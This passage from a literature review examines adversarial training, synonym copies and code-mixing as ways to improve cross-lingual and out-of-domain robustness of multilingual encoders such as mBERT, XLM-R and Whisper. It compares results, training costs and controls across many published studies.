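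### Distant languages and pairs in two languages

Huang and colleagues found that synonym copies helped more in languages further from English, with distance measured using a database of linguistic features. On PAWS-X, the gains were 4.0 points in Japanese and 4.1 in Korean, but 0.6 in Spanish and 1.0 in French. On XNLI, they were 3.0 points in Hindi and 3.2 in Urdu, but 0.4 in Spanish. The researchers reason that distant languages have larger differences $\delta$ and therefore more failures that the copies can repair.

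This fits the theory slightly oddly, because if robust training works by covering the area around each English sentence, it should reach the nearest languages first and the most distant ones last. But distant languages also have more room to improve. Ordinary mBERT was wrong on 25.8% of the Korean pairs in PAWS-X and 14.6% of the German ones, and the synonym copies removed about 16% of the errors in both. The pattern holds up better on XNLI when gains are measured as a share of errors. There, the copies removed over 7% of the errors in Hindi and Urdu and only about 2% in Spanish and French. However, they also removed only 2% in Swahili, which is distant from English too.

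The gains were larger when the two sentences of a pair were in different languages. Huang and colleagues tested the same models, trained only on English pairs, on every combination of languages. The table shows separate averages for same-language and mixed-language pairs, calculated from the paper's scores for each combination.

| Test | Ordinary | Random noise | Synonym copies |
|---|---|---|---|
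| PAWS-X, one language | 83.4 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| PAWS-X, two languages | 69.3 | 75.2 | 76.5 |
| XNLI, one language | 66.0 | 66.0 | 67.6 |
| XNLI, two languages | 53.8 | 55.6 | 57.4 |

On PAWS-X, training on copies of the English examples with words replaced by synonyms raised accuracy by 7 points when the two sentences in a pair were in different languages and by 2 points when they were in the same language. On XNLI, random noise added almost 2 points to the average for mixed-language pairs but had no effect on the average for same-language pairs. Huang and colleagues don't give mixed-language results for adversarial training.

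These results support their argument better than the single-language averages do. When both sentences are in Korean, the difference from English affects both similarly, and some of it may cancel out when the classifier compares them. If one of them is in English instead, nothing cancels, so tolerance of small differences should help more. But the shortcut explanation predicts the same pattern, because sentences in different languages share few words. Random noise leaves the words unchanged, so its gain is harder to explain by the shortcut.

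Even when trained with synonym copies, mBERT scored about 10 points lower on mixed-language XNLI pairs than on single-language ones, compared with 12 points lower after ordinary training. CAT's accuracy dropped much less on a similar test, but it had trained on mixed pairs. Wang and colleagues ran the same test with their self-generated substitutes and averaged 56.8% over all combinations, including single-language pairs. Random noise averaged 56.3%, and Huang and colleagues' synonym copies averaged 58.0%. Wang and colleagues leave the synonym method out of this comparison, and elsewhere they treat it as not directly comparable because the synonym list is external data.

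### What the extra robustness costs

Random noise adds the least work to training of the three methods. It needs no attack or extra data, and it leaves the number of steps and the single pass per step unchanged. On PAWS-X it gave a gain of 2.1 points, and the only extra work was the search for a suitable noise level. Adversarial training needs at least one more pass per step to find the perturbation, and Huang and colleagues don't state how many rounds of attack they used.

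The synonym copies are harder to account for. Huang and colleagues made ten copies of each PAWS-X example and three of each XNLI example. They don't report the number of epochs or steps, but say they followed the XTREME scripts for other settings. *XTREME* reports that mBERT was generally trained for two epochs with a batch size of 32, and *Consistency Regularization for Cross-Lingual Fine-Tuning* gives the sizes of the datasets. If Huang and colleagues kept the original examples and trained for two epochs, the numbers would be as follows.

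| Dataset | Original examples | Copies of each | Ordinary steps | Steps with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 49,400 | 10 | about 3,100 | about 34,000 |
| XNLI | 392,000 | 3 | 24,500 | 98,000 |

The instructions uclanlp published with the code are consistent with this. The user generates the copies and then trains on the enlarged data, with no mention of shortening the run. So the copies probably made training four times as long on XNLI and eleven times as long on PAWS-X. The evaluation commands load the best saved version of the model, which could come from well before the end of the run, but a longer run still produces more versions to choose from.

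This weakens the comparison between synonyms and the other methods. Huang and colleagues also found that accuracy on PAWS-X rose with the number of copies up to about ten, which they attribute to better coverage of the area around each sentence. Longer training could also have contributed, but they report no equally long run on unaltered English to test this.

Ding and colleagues provide some evidence that such long training isn't necessary. They trained on the same copies for one epoch, pairing each copy with its original. Without their two extra losses, which leaves little more than synonym augmentation, mBERT scored 66.4% in Arabic and 62.8% in Hindi, compared with 66.4% and 62.7% for Huang and colleagues. But if the epoch used all three XNLI copies, the model processed six examples for every original one, three times as many as in an ordinary two-epoch run.

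Under CAT's rule for matching steps, the two-epoch schedule allows only one synonym copy of each example. *Consistency Regularization for Cross-Lingual Fine-Tuning* used ten epochs for both tasks, which would allow nine copies, enough for the XNLI setting and almost enough for the PAWS-X setting.

### Adding unlabelled and synthetic text

Dong and colleagues then combined adversarial training with self-learning, in which a model trains on its own labels. Their model first trains on English with perturbed embeddings. It then classifies unlabelled documents in the target language and adds its 50 most confident predictions for each class to the training set. The model retrains, and the cycle repeats until validation accuracy has not improved for two rounds.

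On the news documents, self-learning without perturbations averaged 82.7% across the seven languages. Adding random noise gave 83.5%, and adding adversarial noise gave 85.6%. They also classified the intent behind requests to a digital assistant, such as setting an alarm:

| Training | Spanish | Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.42 | 62.77 |
| Adversarial | 87.87 | 67.20 |
| Self-learning | 88.33 | 71.51 |
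| Both | 92.41 | 75.95 |

The two techniques complement each other, and Thai benefits from adversarial training here, unlike on XNLI. But the method needs unlabelled text from the target language: 1,000 documents per language for the news task, and 3,000 Spanish or 2,000 Thai requests for the other task. Each update takes two passes, and every round of self-learning adds another training run. This fits within an ordinary step budget for 1,000 documents, since five epochs in batches of 64 take about 80 steps, but it would far exceed that budget on a dataset the size of MNLI.

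For inference, Dong and colleagues added synthetic English examples instead. Besides rearranging sentences, they trained a text generator to write a hypothesis for a given premise and label. The hypothesis often didn't match the label, so they used a RoBERTa-large classifier to correct labels and discard examples it classified with low confidence. Without this step, adding the generated examples and PGD gave an average accuracy of 67.7%, below the 69.1% of ordinary training.

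| Training data for XLM-R base | Without PGD | With PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 original examples | 69.1 | 69.9 |
| with 20,000 rearranged | 68.8 | 70.7 |
| with 80,000 generated | 70.4 | 71.5 |
| with both | not reported | 73.0 |

PGD helped more when the training data included synthetic examples than when it didn't. That fits their view that adversarial training helps a model cope with noisy data, though the larger dataset could also explain it. Combining the two takes 24 times as many passes per epoch, because there are six times as many examples and three rounds of PGD require four passes per update. Preparing the data also requires two text generators, an English classifier larger than the model itself, and 200,000 aligned English-German sentence pairs. For comparison, Ding and colleagues reached 74.8% with ordinary training of XLM-R base on the full English dataset. The synthetic method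 is therefore mainly of interest for tasks with little labelled data.

### Results with XLM-R

Most of the reported gains were measured on mBERT, and they shrink with XLM-R, which is better at transfer to begin with. When Ding and colleagues repeated the synonym method on XLM-R base, average accuracy rose from 74.8% to 75.3% on XNLI and from 85.7% to 86.3% on PAWS-X, about a third of the gains that Huang and colleagues found with mBERT. Accuracy still rose by 2.0 points for Hindi on XNLI and 1.8 points for Korean on PAWS-X, but it fell for English, Bulgarian and Turkish on XNLI.

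Ding and colleagues' own method did somewhat better, with 75.8% and 87.1%. It uses the same synonym copies but adds two losses. One pushes a sentence's average embedding away from its copy's, and the other keeps the attention patterns between words similar. The aim is to move English sentences out of their own cluster towards other languages. The model improves even though the training makes the embeddings of near-identical sentences less alike. When they replaced the push with Gaussian noise, XLM-R lost 0.5 points in French and Thai and nothing in Spanish, so noise may provide most of the same benefit.

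Adversarial training did better on XLM-R large. In *Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding*, Pereira, Liu and colleagues (2021) changed the direction of the attack. Ordinary attacks push an input away from its correct label, wherever that leads. The targeted version keeps count of the model's errors and picks a wrong label in proportion to how often the model confuses it with the right one. If the model often mistakes contradictions for neutral pairs, most attacks on contradictions push them towards neutral. The training loss then combines the ordinary loss with a penalty for predicting different labels for the original and perturbed inputs:

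$$L(f(x),y) + \alpha\, L\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big)$$

After adversarial training on English, XLM-R large averaged 81.7% on XNLI, compared with a published 80.9% for ordinary training. No language lost accuracy. Thai gained 1.6 points, Hindi 1.5, Urdu 1.3 and Swahili 0.2, while German stayed the same. The average improvement is modest, and Pereira and colleagues don't report how much it varies across seeds. They list scores of 81.2% and 81.4% for R3F and R4F, which use random noise, so more than a third of the gain may not require adversarial perturbations.

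Targeted training uses no extra data and the same number of steps as ordinary fine-tuning, but each step takes more computation. Pereira and colleagues say that, with one round of attack, training takes roughly twice as long. Counting passes gives a slightly higher figure, because each update needs one pass to find the perturbation, one for the original input and one for the perturbed input.

A related method also helped with idioms. Pereira and Kobayashi (2022), in *OCHADAI at SemEval-2022 Task 2*, trained models on English and Portuguese to decide whether an expression such as "night owl" is idiomatic. With one round of untargeted attack, F1 on development-set expressions absent from the training data rose from 0.554 to 0.620 for mBERT and from 0.708 to 0.738 for XLM-R large. The development set was also in English and Portuguese, so the improvement on new expressions is little evidence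 of transfer to new languages. Galician, which had no training data, appeared only in the test set, and Pereira and Kobayashi report no test results for an ordinarily trained model.

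## Later code-mixed and multilingual training across tasks and models

Tan and Joty tested CAT on one task and one encoder. Other researchers have trained models on mixed or attacked text for sentiment, dialogue, hate speech, the detection of machine-written text and speech recognition. None of the studies discussed here repeats CAT with its step budget and attack-based language weights, so they can't confirm its results, but they show whether similar gains appear when the task, the languages and the method of mixing change.

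### Ordinary text in other languages

Random code-mixing without an adversarial attack predates CAT. In *CoSDA-ML*, Qin, Ni and colleagues (2020) randomly chose some of the English sentences in each batch, then some of the words in those sentences, and replaced each chosen word with a dictionary translation into a random language. If the dictionary listed several translations, they picked one at random, regardless of context. The method needs no translation system or word alignment, and each training step still takes one pass.

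They tried it on five tasks. One, dialogue state tracking, requires a model to record what the user has asked for so far. The table shows some of the results for mBERT, all on ordinary text in a single language.

| Test | mBERT | With random mixing |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI, 15 languages (accuracy) | 66.3 | 69.7 |
| News topics, 8 languages (accuracy) | 74.5 | 81.8 |
| Sentiment, Spanish (F1) | 93.1 | 95.2 |
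| Sentiment, Basque (F1) | 73.1 | 85.7 |
| Purpose of a request, Spanish (accuracy) | 73.7 | 94.8 |
| Purpose of a request, Thai (accuracy) | 28.2 | 76.8 |
| Dialogue state, German (all goals correct) | 15.0 | 63.2 |

The gain on XNLI is one of the smallest, so the benefit of mixing is clearly not limited to XNLI. This gain is about as large as the 3.04 points that CAT gained over English-only training, although the encoders differ, so a clean gain of this size doesn't seem to require attack statistics.

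Qin and colleagues did not match the budgets. They searched over 4 to 100 epochs and over learning rates, batch sizes and replacement rates, but took the mBERT scores for XNLI from an earlier paper. Better tuning could explain part of the small gains, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from 15% to 63%.

On the requests, they also compared fresh mixing in every batch with a static version, in which the mixed sentences apparently stayed the same throughout training. Part of the task was to label the words that give details such as times and places. For Spanish, F1 on this part was 51.7 without mixing, 75.2 with static mixing and 80.4 with fresh mixing. For Thai, the scores were 10.6, 28.1 and 37.3. Variety in the mixed sentences evidently helps, which is another reason to expect less from CAT under a short schedule.

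### Mixed test sentences

Birshert and Artemova (2021), in *Call Larisa Ivanovna*, attacked mBERT and XLM-R models that interpret requests about air travel. The models identify the user's intent, such as finding a flight, and label the words that fill its slots, such as the departure city and date. The dataset, MultiATIS++, has about 5,000 training requests in each of seven languages.

Their two attacks resemble Polygloss and Bumblebee. One replaces single words, and the other uses word alignment. Each inserts text from only one foreign language. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the model got the intent and every slot right.

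| Training data | Before attack | Alignment attack | Word attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven languages | 83 | 35 | 14 |
| English only | 60 | 10 | 5 |

For the models trained on all seven languages, the word attack reduced slot F1 from 0.95 to 0.60, but intent accuracy only from 98% to 88%. XNLI results may therefore understate how much code-mixing harms tasks that require a label for each word.

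As a defence, they made 29,304 mixed requests by replacing words at random with probability 0.5, the same rate as CAT. They continued the encoder's masked-word pretraining on these, then trained it on ordinary labelled requests. The mixed requests needed no labels, but the extra pretraining stage means the method isn't step-matched.

Under attack, the defence almost doubled the share of fully correct requests for the English-only models and raised it by about 15% in relative terms for the others. For the alignment attack, that would be a rise from 35% to about 40%, still less than half of the original 83%. This doesn't support the abstract's claim that performance on mixed text stays comparable to that on monolingual text. On ordinary text, the defence barely affected the models trained on all languages. The English-only models got slightly better at recognising intents in most languages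 but worse in the Asian ones.

In *IndoRobusta*, Adilazuarda, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2023) used Indonesian as the matrix language and inserted words from English, Javanese, Sundanese or Malay. They masked each word in turn to measure how much it contributed to the model's confidence in the correct label, then translated the most important 40% of words. They compared three ways of training on the resulting texts, using a sentiment dataset of 12,760 texts and an emotion dataset of 4,403. The table shows accuracy for XLM-R base, averaged over three runs. The mixed scores in the top row are calculated from the drops in accuracy they report.

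| Training | Emotion, ordinary | Emotion, mixed | Sentiment, ordinary | Sentiment, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 72.88 | 60.23 | 91.53 | 87.59 |
| Mixed text | 57.59 | 68.40 | 59.31 | 91.37 |
| Ordinary, then mixed | 72.17 | 69.11 | 68.08 | 93.87 |
| Both together | 74.38 | 67.26 | 93.77 | 92.21 |

Training on both ordinary and code-mixed text worked best overall, and leaving out the ordinary text hurt performance. But the gains on ordinary text may come partly from longer training. The original models trained for 5 epochs on sentiment and 10 on emotion, while the others could train for up to 15. If each example had one code-mixed copy, joint training on sentiment could take up to six times as many steps as ordinary training.

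The sentiment scores on mixed text also look suspiciously high. After training on ordinary and then mixed text, the model scored 93.87% on mixed sentences but only 68.08% on ordinary Indonesian. This may be because the attack uses the correct label to decide which words to translate. If a negative review praises the food but complains about the service, the attack tends to translate the complaint. The foreign words then mark the evidence for the right answer, even in the test sentences, and a model can learn to rely on them. CAT avoids this in training because it chooses phrases at random.

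Pretraining on the inserted languages didn't necessarily help, either. On the emotion task, two models pretrained on Indonesian lost about 10 points on mixed text, while the three multilingual models lost between 12 and 13. Adilazuarda and colleagues suggest that the online text used for pretraining already contained a lot of Indonesian mixed with English.

### Defences trained on other attacks

A model can also learn to withstand code-mixing without training on deliberately mixed text. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GREATER, which trains an XLM-R base classifier to detect machine-written text alongside an adversary that tries to disguise it. The adversary uses a separate model to estimate which words matter most, perturbs their embeddings and converts the results back into real words. It substitutes these one at a time until the detector classifies the text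 as human-written, then undoes any unnecessary changes. The detector trains on both the original and the altered text.

They then tested the detector on texts in which some words had been swapped for German, Arabic or Russian ones. The table shows how often these swaps made a detector miss machine-written text it had previously caught.

| Training | Dictionary replacements (%) | Translation-model replacements (%) |
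|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.58 | 47.91 |
| With paraphrases | 34.08 | 30.21 |
| With randomly masked words | 27.78 | 10.80 |
| GREATER | 1.13 | 1.02 |

Even random masking helped considerably, so noise that involves no other language might provide some of CAT's robustness. But a detector can often ignore a foreign word, and doing so is riskier in natural language inference. The robustness measure also covers only machine-written texts, so a detector that labelled nearly everything as machine-written would look very robust.

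The German and Urdu tests give some reason to worry about this. GREATER had the best average accuracy, but other defences beat it in each language.

| Training | German accuracy | Urdu accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.30 | 56.01 | 62.16 |
| With paraphrases | 73.06 | 56.88 | 64.97 |
| With random embedding noise | 65.04 | 70.62 | 67.83 |
| GREATER | 72.86 | 66.24 | 69.55 |

GREATER's F1 in Urdu was 74.89, well above its accuracy. If about half of the Urdu texts were human-written, these scores imply that it caught nearly all the machine-written texts but wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the human-written ones. The ordinary detector wrongly flagged a similar share, so GREATER neither caused nor solved the problem.

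All the defences trained for six epochs on 8,000 examples, but they differed in computation because GREATER's adversary has to query the detector repeatedly for every text it alters. In later attacks, the adversary needed an average of 63 queries per text against an ordinary detector and 191 against the one trained with GREATER.

For Bangla, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025), in *destroR*, trained five encoders on four sentiment datasets, adding paraphrases, back-translations or examples from all their attacks. The strongest attack, BAE, which replaces words with suggestions from a masked language model, still changed 56.2% of correct predictions after training with paraphrases and 51.7% after training with all attack types. The paper reports no matching figures for undefended models and uses a single random seed, so the benefit of adversarial training is unknown.

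BanglishBERT, which the paper describes as a code-mixed variant of a Bangla encoder, was the easiest model to fool. The BAE attack succeeded against it 64.2% of the time, compared with 40.2% for MuRIL, an encoder for Indian languages. None of the attacks was designed to mix languages, so these results don't test robustness to code-mixing, but pretraining on mixed text evidently doesn't protect a model against attacks in general.

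### Real and synthetic mixed text

Synthetic mixing is useful mainly if it helps with what people actually write. Kodali, Shivkumar and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Multilingual Models to Code-Mixed Tasks via Model Merging*, tested this on real English-Hindi and English-Spanish text. They first continued XLM-R's pretraining on unlabelled mixed text, then fine-tuned it on labelled mixed text. In some runs, they merged the model with the original before fine-tuning. If $\theta$ are the original parameters and $\theta_{\text{mix}}$ the parameters after the extra pretraining, the merged model starts from

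$$\theta + \lambda(\theta_{\text{mix}}-\theta)$$

A value of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 keeps only part of the change, which is meant to preserve the model's ability in each separate language.

They also compared a real English-Hindi sentiment corpus with a synthetic one of the same size. They made the synthetic corpus with a toolkit based on linguistic theories of code-switching and filtered out unnatural sentences. The table gives mean F1 for XLM-R on three sets of real code-mixed text.

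| Test set | Fine-tuning only | Synthetic text first | Real text first | Real text first, then merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUECoS | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| SentiMix | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| A smaller third set | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Synthetic text was almost as useful as real text, but neither helped much. CAT's random replacements are probably less natural than this filtered corpus, so they might do worse. Kodali and colleagues write that merging adds one or two points beyond extra pretraining, but their mean scores rise on only one of these three sets. None of the runs with extra pretraining is step-matched.

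Training on real mixed text also helped a little in a small experiment by Xie, Babbar and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual Language Models for Code-Switched Input Data*. They continued mBERT's pretraining on tweets that mix Spanish and English, then tested it on four tasks. It matched or beat the original mBERT on all of them, and improved most at part-of-speech tagging. Accuracy is a poor measure for one task, finding names, because a model that labels almost every word as not a name can score 97.59% with an F1 of 0.0031.

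Kodali and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to CAT's tests with Filipino and Indonesian. They tested sentiment models on English-Tamil and English-Malayalam text without training on either pair. XLM-R scored 0.52 and 0.49 after training on labelled English, and 0.61 and 0.58 after training on labelled English-Hindi. Merging in the extra pretraining on unlabelled mixed text lowered the English-Hindi model's scores to 0.59 and 0.57. The gain from labelled English-Hindi text therefore carried over to new language pairs, but there was nearly three times as much of it as labelled English, so it's unclear how much of the 9-point gain came from mixing.

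Data collected in a new language often differ in other ways too. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, tried to separate the effect of language from that of other differences. They trained mBERT on one English dataset of offensive posts, then tested it on a second dataset in English, French and Arabic. They attributed the drop in performance on the second English set to the change of dataset, and any further drop in French or Arabic to language.

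| Test data | Macro F1 | Loss due to dataset | Further loss due to language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset, English | 0.795 | – | – |
| New dataset, English | 0.431 | 0.364 | – |
| New dataset, French | 0.366 | 0.364 | 0.065 |
| New dataset, Arabic | 0.254 | 0.364 | 0.177 |

By this calculation, the change of dataset caused 85% of the loss in French and 67% in Arabic. A perfectly language-invariant classifier would still have lost 36 points. This kind of loss can't appear on XNLI because its test sets are translations of the same sentences.

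The exact split is less certain because the three sets also differ in their proportion of inoffensive posts, which ranges from 11.8% in English to 27.3% in Arabic. The Arabic score also had little room to fall further, since a model that labelled every Arabic post inoffensive would score about 0.21. The true effect of language may therefore be larger than 0.177.

Ren and colleagues then trained on both datasets together, without mixing languages within sentences. Like the joint training that helped UniBERT, this improved results in other languages, raising the Arabic score to between 0.650 and 0.680 and the French score to between 0.563 and 0.637. The score on the original English test fell by 3 to 4 points, and a similar loss could go unnoticed in CAT's averages.

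### Mixed text in language-model pretraining

Large language models learn most of what they know from unlabelled text, so researchers have moved code-mixing into pretraining. In *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens of English and 600 million of Chinese. About half of the Chinese documents already contained some English, often product names or technical terms.

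They replaced every mixed document with an unmixed one from the same source. In a control run, they replaced the same number of unmixed documents. Average accuracy on two Chinese tests was 37.9% in the control run but 32.8% without mixed text. A score for how closely the model matched parallel English and Chinese sentences fell from 0.66 to 0.43. CAT lacks this kind of direct measurement. The lower scores suggest that mixed text helps align languages, but removing those documents also removed much of the text on technical subjects, which could account for part of the difference.

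Next, they created mixed text by putting Chinese words or sentences into English documents. The table compares adding this text with adding ordinary Chinese documents. The Chinese scores are averages over tests of general knowledge, language understanding and reasoning.

| Addition to the training data | New Chinese tokens | Chinese accuracy | English accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.4 | 58.8 |
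| Ordinary Chinese | 2 billion | 43.0 | 59.3 |
| English with Chinese words | 100 million | 43.1 | 59.3 |
| English with Chinese words | 2 billion | 44.9 | 59.1 |
| English with Chinese words or sentences | 2 billion | 45.7 | 59.4 |

With equal numbers of new Chinese tokens, training on the best mixture beat training on ordinary Chinese text by 2.7 points. A small amount of mixed text did as well as 20 times as much ordinary Chinese. Replacing English text with a translation worked better than keeping it and adding the translation in brackets. However, ordinary Chinese was better for predicting Chinese Wikipedia articles, with a perplexity of 29.0 against 34.1 for the best mixture (lower is better).

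Wang and colleagues also found the advantage on XNLI after fine-tuning both 2-billion-token models on the English data only. The model pretrained on the best mixture scored 70.78% in Chinese, compared with 67.31% for the one pretrained on extra Chinese, while their English scores were almost equal. CAT showed no such advantage over translate-train on clean text.

The controls may explain the difference. Translate-train used the same translations as CAT, but the ordinary Chinese documents involved neither the translation system that Wang and colleagues used for their mixed sentences nor GPT-4o-mini, which produced examples for the model that mixed in single words. A closer equivalent to translate-train would add whole English documents translated into Chinese by the same system. Without that control, some of the gain could come from the translations rather than the mixing.

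The gains also varied by language. When they divided 3 billion new tokens among three languages, mixed text beat ordinary text by 3.3 points in Chinese, 2.8 in Romanian and 0.7 in Bengali. English accuracy was 56.1% with mixed text, 57.3% with ordinary text and 58.1% with neither. They blame Bengali's small gain on poor data, including poor synthetic sentences.

Another approach changes the order of the training data. *Code-Switching Curriculum Learning for Multilingual Transfer in LLMs* (2024) starts with a model trained mainly on English and imitates how people learn a second language. The model trains first on sentences with individual words switched, then gradually moves to text entirely in the new language. Showing that the order itself helps would require comparing this model with one trained on the same text in random order. The experiments by Wang and colleagues can't show this because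 they varied the content of the data rather than its order.

### When mixing damages a strong model

Most of the gains so far came from models that were weak in the test language or on mixed text. Ugan and Waibel (2026), in *Adding Robust Code-Switching Capabilities to High Performance Multilingual ASR*, started with Whisper, a speech recogniser that was already good at both German and English. They used GPT-4o to put English words with German endings into German sentences, and a speech synthesiser to read the results aloud.

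They trained Whisper on these recordings with LoRA, a common method, and with a Bayesian version of it. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction, $\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}AB$, where $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices, $r$ is their width and $\alpha$ scales the correction. The Bayesian version learns a probability distribution for each entry of $A$ and $B$, with a penalty that keeps most entries close to zero. The table gives error rates in percent, and its last column counts only the English words in mixed speech.

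| Training | German | English | Mixed speech | English words in mixed speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Whisper | 8.53 | 13.56 | 11.49 | 26.59 |
| LoRA, 1,000 recordings | 44.15 | 66.05 | 66.00 | 82.30 |
| LoRA, 246,000 recordings | 13.00 | 33.19 | 20.02 | 43.47 |
| Bayesian LoRA, 1,000 recordings | 11.59 | 15.00 | 13.31 | 23.60 |
| Bayesian LoRA, 246,000 recordings | 9.29 | 13.59 | 10.88 | 20.84 |

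Standard LoRA made Whisper worse at everything, including the code-mixed speech it was trained on. More data reduced the damage but didn't remove it. With Bayesian LoRA and all the recordings, Whisper got better at code-mixed speech and hardly changed on English, though it made slightly more errors on German.

Ugan and Waibel conclude that how a strong model is adapted to new data matters more than how elaborate the data are. Their experiment supports this for their setup, but mixing languages may not have caused the harm. The recordings used synthetic voices, which could have damaged recognition of real speech even without any English words. Both methods used a learning rate of 0.001, and a lower one might have made standard LoRA less harmful.

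Their abstract also combines the best results of two different models. The 32.87% reduction in errors on English words came from 1,000 strictly filtered recordings, while the 5.31% reduction in errors on all words came from the full set of 246,000.

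## Adversarial training and English test sets from other domains

When Ren and colleagues tested their offensive-language classifier on a second English dataset, its F1 fell by 36 points even though the language was the same. *GLUE-X* (2022), a benchmark that tests classifiers on data from other sources, also reports significant losses in every setting. If adversarial training makes classifiers more reliable in general, it should reduce these losses. In English, it reduces them only slightly, and only with some methods.

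### New domains, adversarial questions and automatic attacks

Papers often use the words "robustness" and "out-of-distribution" for three kinds of test that make quite different demands on a model.

| Test | Where the examples come from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New domain | People wrote them with no model in mind | Training on film reviews, testing on reviews of businesses |
| Adversarially collected questions | People write questions until a model fails | ANLI, an inference dataset collected in three increasingly hard rounds |
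| Automatic attack | A program changes words until the prediction changes | TextFooler |

Training on synonym substitutions prepares a model for synonym attacks because an attacked film review is still a film review. Restaurant reviews have different topics and vocabulary, and replacing words with synonyms cannot turn a film review into one. ANLI's examples may require reasoning that the model never learned. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) points to a gap between adversarial robustness and realistic evaluation on unfamiliar data. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) uses separate benchmarks for the two kinds of robustness.

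### Training on word substitutions

Yoo and Qi designed A2T ("Attacking to Training") to make word substitution fast enough for use during training. The attack ranks the words of a text by

$$I(x_i) = \|\nabla_{e_i} L(\theta, x, y)\|_1$$

which adds up the absolute values of the loss gradient at the embedding $e_i$ of word $x_i$. A single pass ranks the whole text, whereas TextFooler deletes each word in turn and runs the model again each time. A2T then works down the ranking, replacing words with their neighbours in a set of word vectors adjusted to keep synonyms close together. It rejects a replacement if the part of speech changes or if DistilBERT, a small encoder, rates the new text as too different from the original. The gradient ranking accounts for about three-quarters of the time that A2T saves over TextFooler.

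A2T starts with one ordinary epoch of training. Before each of three further epochs, it attacks the current model until it has generated adversarial examples equal in number to 20% of the training set, then adds them to the original data. The four epochs therefore take only 15% more steps than four ordinary ones. Most of the extra time goes into the attack. Yoo and Qi also tried attacking larger shares of the IMDB film reviews, but 20% gave the most robust model.

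They tested BERT and RoBERTa on new domains, using two sets of film reviews (IMDB and the smaller MR), Yelp business reviews, MNLI, and an inference dataset based on image captions (SNLI).

| Trained on | Tested on | BERT, ordinary | BERT, A2T | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, A2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Yelp | 92.13 | 92.50 | 94.09 | 94.41 |
| MR | Yelp | 90.60 | 88.45 | 93.42 | 93.45 |
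| Yelp | IMDB | 88.31 | 89.24 | 91.94 | 91.86 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 73.34 | 73.79 | 77.66 | 77.88 |

Yoo and Qi point out that accuracy rose in six of the eight cases. However, every gain is under a point, and BERT's loss of 2.15 points after training on MR cancels almost all of them, leaving an average change of 0.01. They trained each model with three random seeds but don't report how much the scores varied.

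A version that takes its substitute words from BERT's predictions did worse. It lowered accuracy on the new domain in seven of eight cases, by up to 5.3 points. The researchers suspect that these substitutes fit the grammar but often change the meaning, which makes the original label wrong.

A2T had a much larger effect on the success of its own attack than on accuracy in other domains. For BERT trained on SNLI, the attack's success rate fell from 53.3% to 15.6%, while accuracy on MNLI rose by less than half a point. A2T gave less protection against TextFooler, whose success rate fell only from 97.5% to 92.2% on SNLI and rose from 55.9% to 57.9% on Yelp.

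Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, repeated part of this experiment with BERT and found that A2T lowered accuracy on Yelp, from 91.24% to 89.97% after training on IMDB and from 87.06% to 83.62% after training on MR. Without adversarial training, BERT trained on MR scored 90.60% on Yelp for Yoo and Qi but 87.06% for Altinisik and colleagues. This difference of 3.5 points is larger than any gain in the table above, and details of the data or the training could explain it.

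### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

Altinisik and colleagues mainly wanted to compare substitutions in the text with perturbations of the embeddings. They tried two methods of perturbing embeddings, each with up to three rounds of PGD. One, which they call PGD-AT, adds the loss on the perturbed input to the ordinary loss. The other, LDS, adds a penalty when the model's predictions for the original and perturbed inputs differ. They also included back-translation of the training text.

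The table gives accuracy on Yelp, the average success rate of four word-substitution attacks (lower is better), and the time for four epochs on IMDB.

| Training | Yelp, from IMDB | Yelp, from MR | Attack success, IMDB | Attack success, MR | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.24 | 87.06 | 63.8 | 62.0 | 79 |
| Back-translation | 91.50 | 87.77 | 41.6 | 56.5 | 211 |
| A2T | 89.97 | 83.62 | 59.5 | 56.1 | 1,601 |
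| LDS | 92.09 | 81.80 | 71.4 | 61.5 | 163 |
| PGD-AT | 92.11 | 88.16 | 66.2 | 60.5 | 158 |

PGD-AT raised accuracy on Yelp by about a point for both training sets, although attacks on the IMDB model succeeded slightly more often than without it. A2T made attacks less successful but lowered accuracy on Yelp. Robustness to word substitution is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy in a new domain.

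Altinisik and colleagues conclude that perturbing embeddings gives the best generalisation, but LDS, one such method, lost more than 5 points on Yelp after training on MR. Their results support back-translation more strongly, though it involves no adversary. It kept or slightly improved accuracy on Yelp, gave the best protection on IMDB, and took about an eighth as long as A2T.

The advantage of PGD-AT is also uncertain. PGD-AT took twice as long as ordinary training, and there was no ordinary run of equal length to compare it with. Altinisik and colleagues give one score per model, so a one-point gain could be partly due to chance.

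They attribute the better generalisation to neurons that specialise in particular parts of speech. To test this, they trained BERT to tag parts of speech and predicted the tags from only the ten most relevant neurons. Accuracy was 34.2% with ordinary training, 35.3% with PGD-AT and 38.6% with LDS. LDS scored highest here but did worst on Yelp after training on MR, so specialised neurons don't explain the Yelp results well.

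### More data and less data

Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, asked whether methods meant to improve accuracy on unfamiliar data also protect against attacks. They used an adversarial method only on images of handwritten digits, where it raised average accuracy on unfamiliar sets of digits from 45.96% to 53.15%. Their text experiments are a useful comparison because they changed only the training data or the loss.

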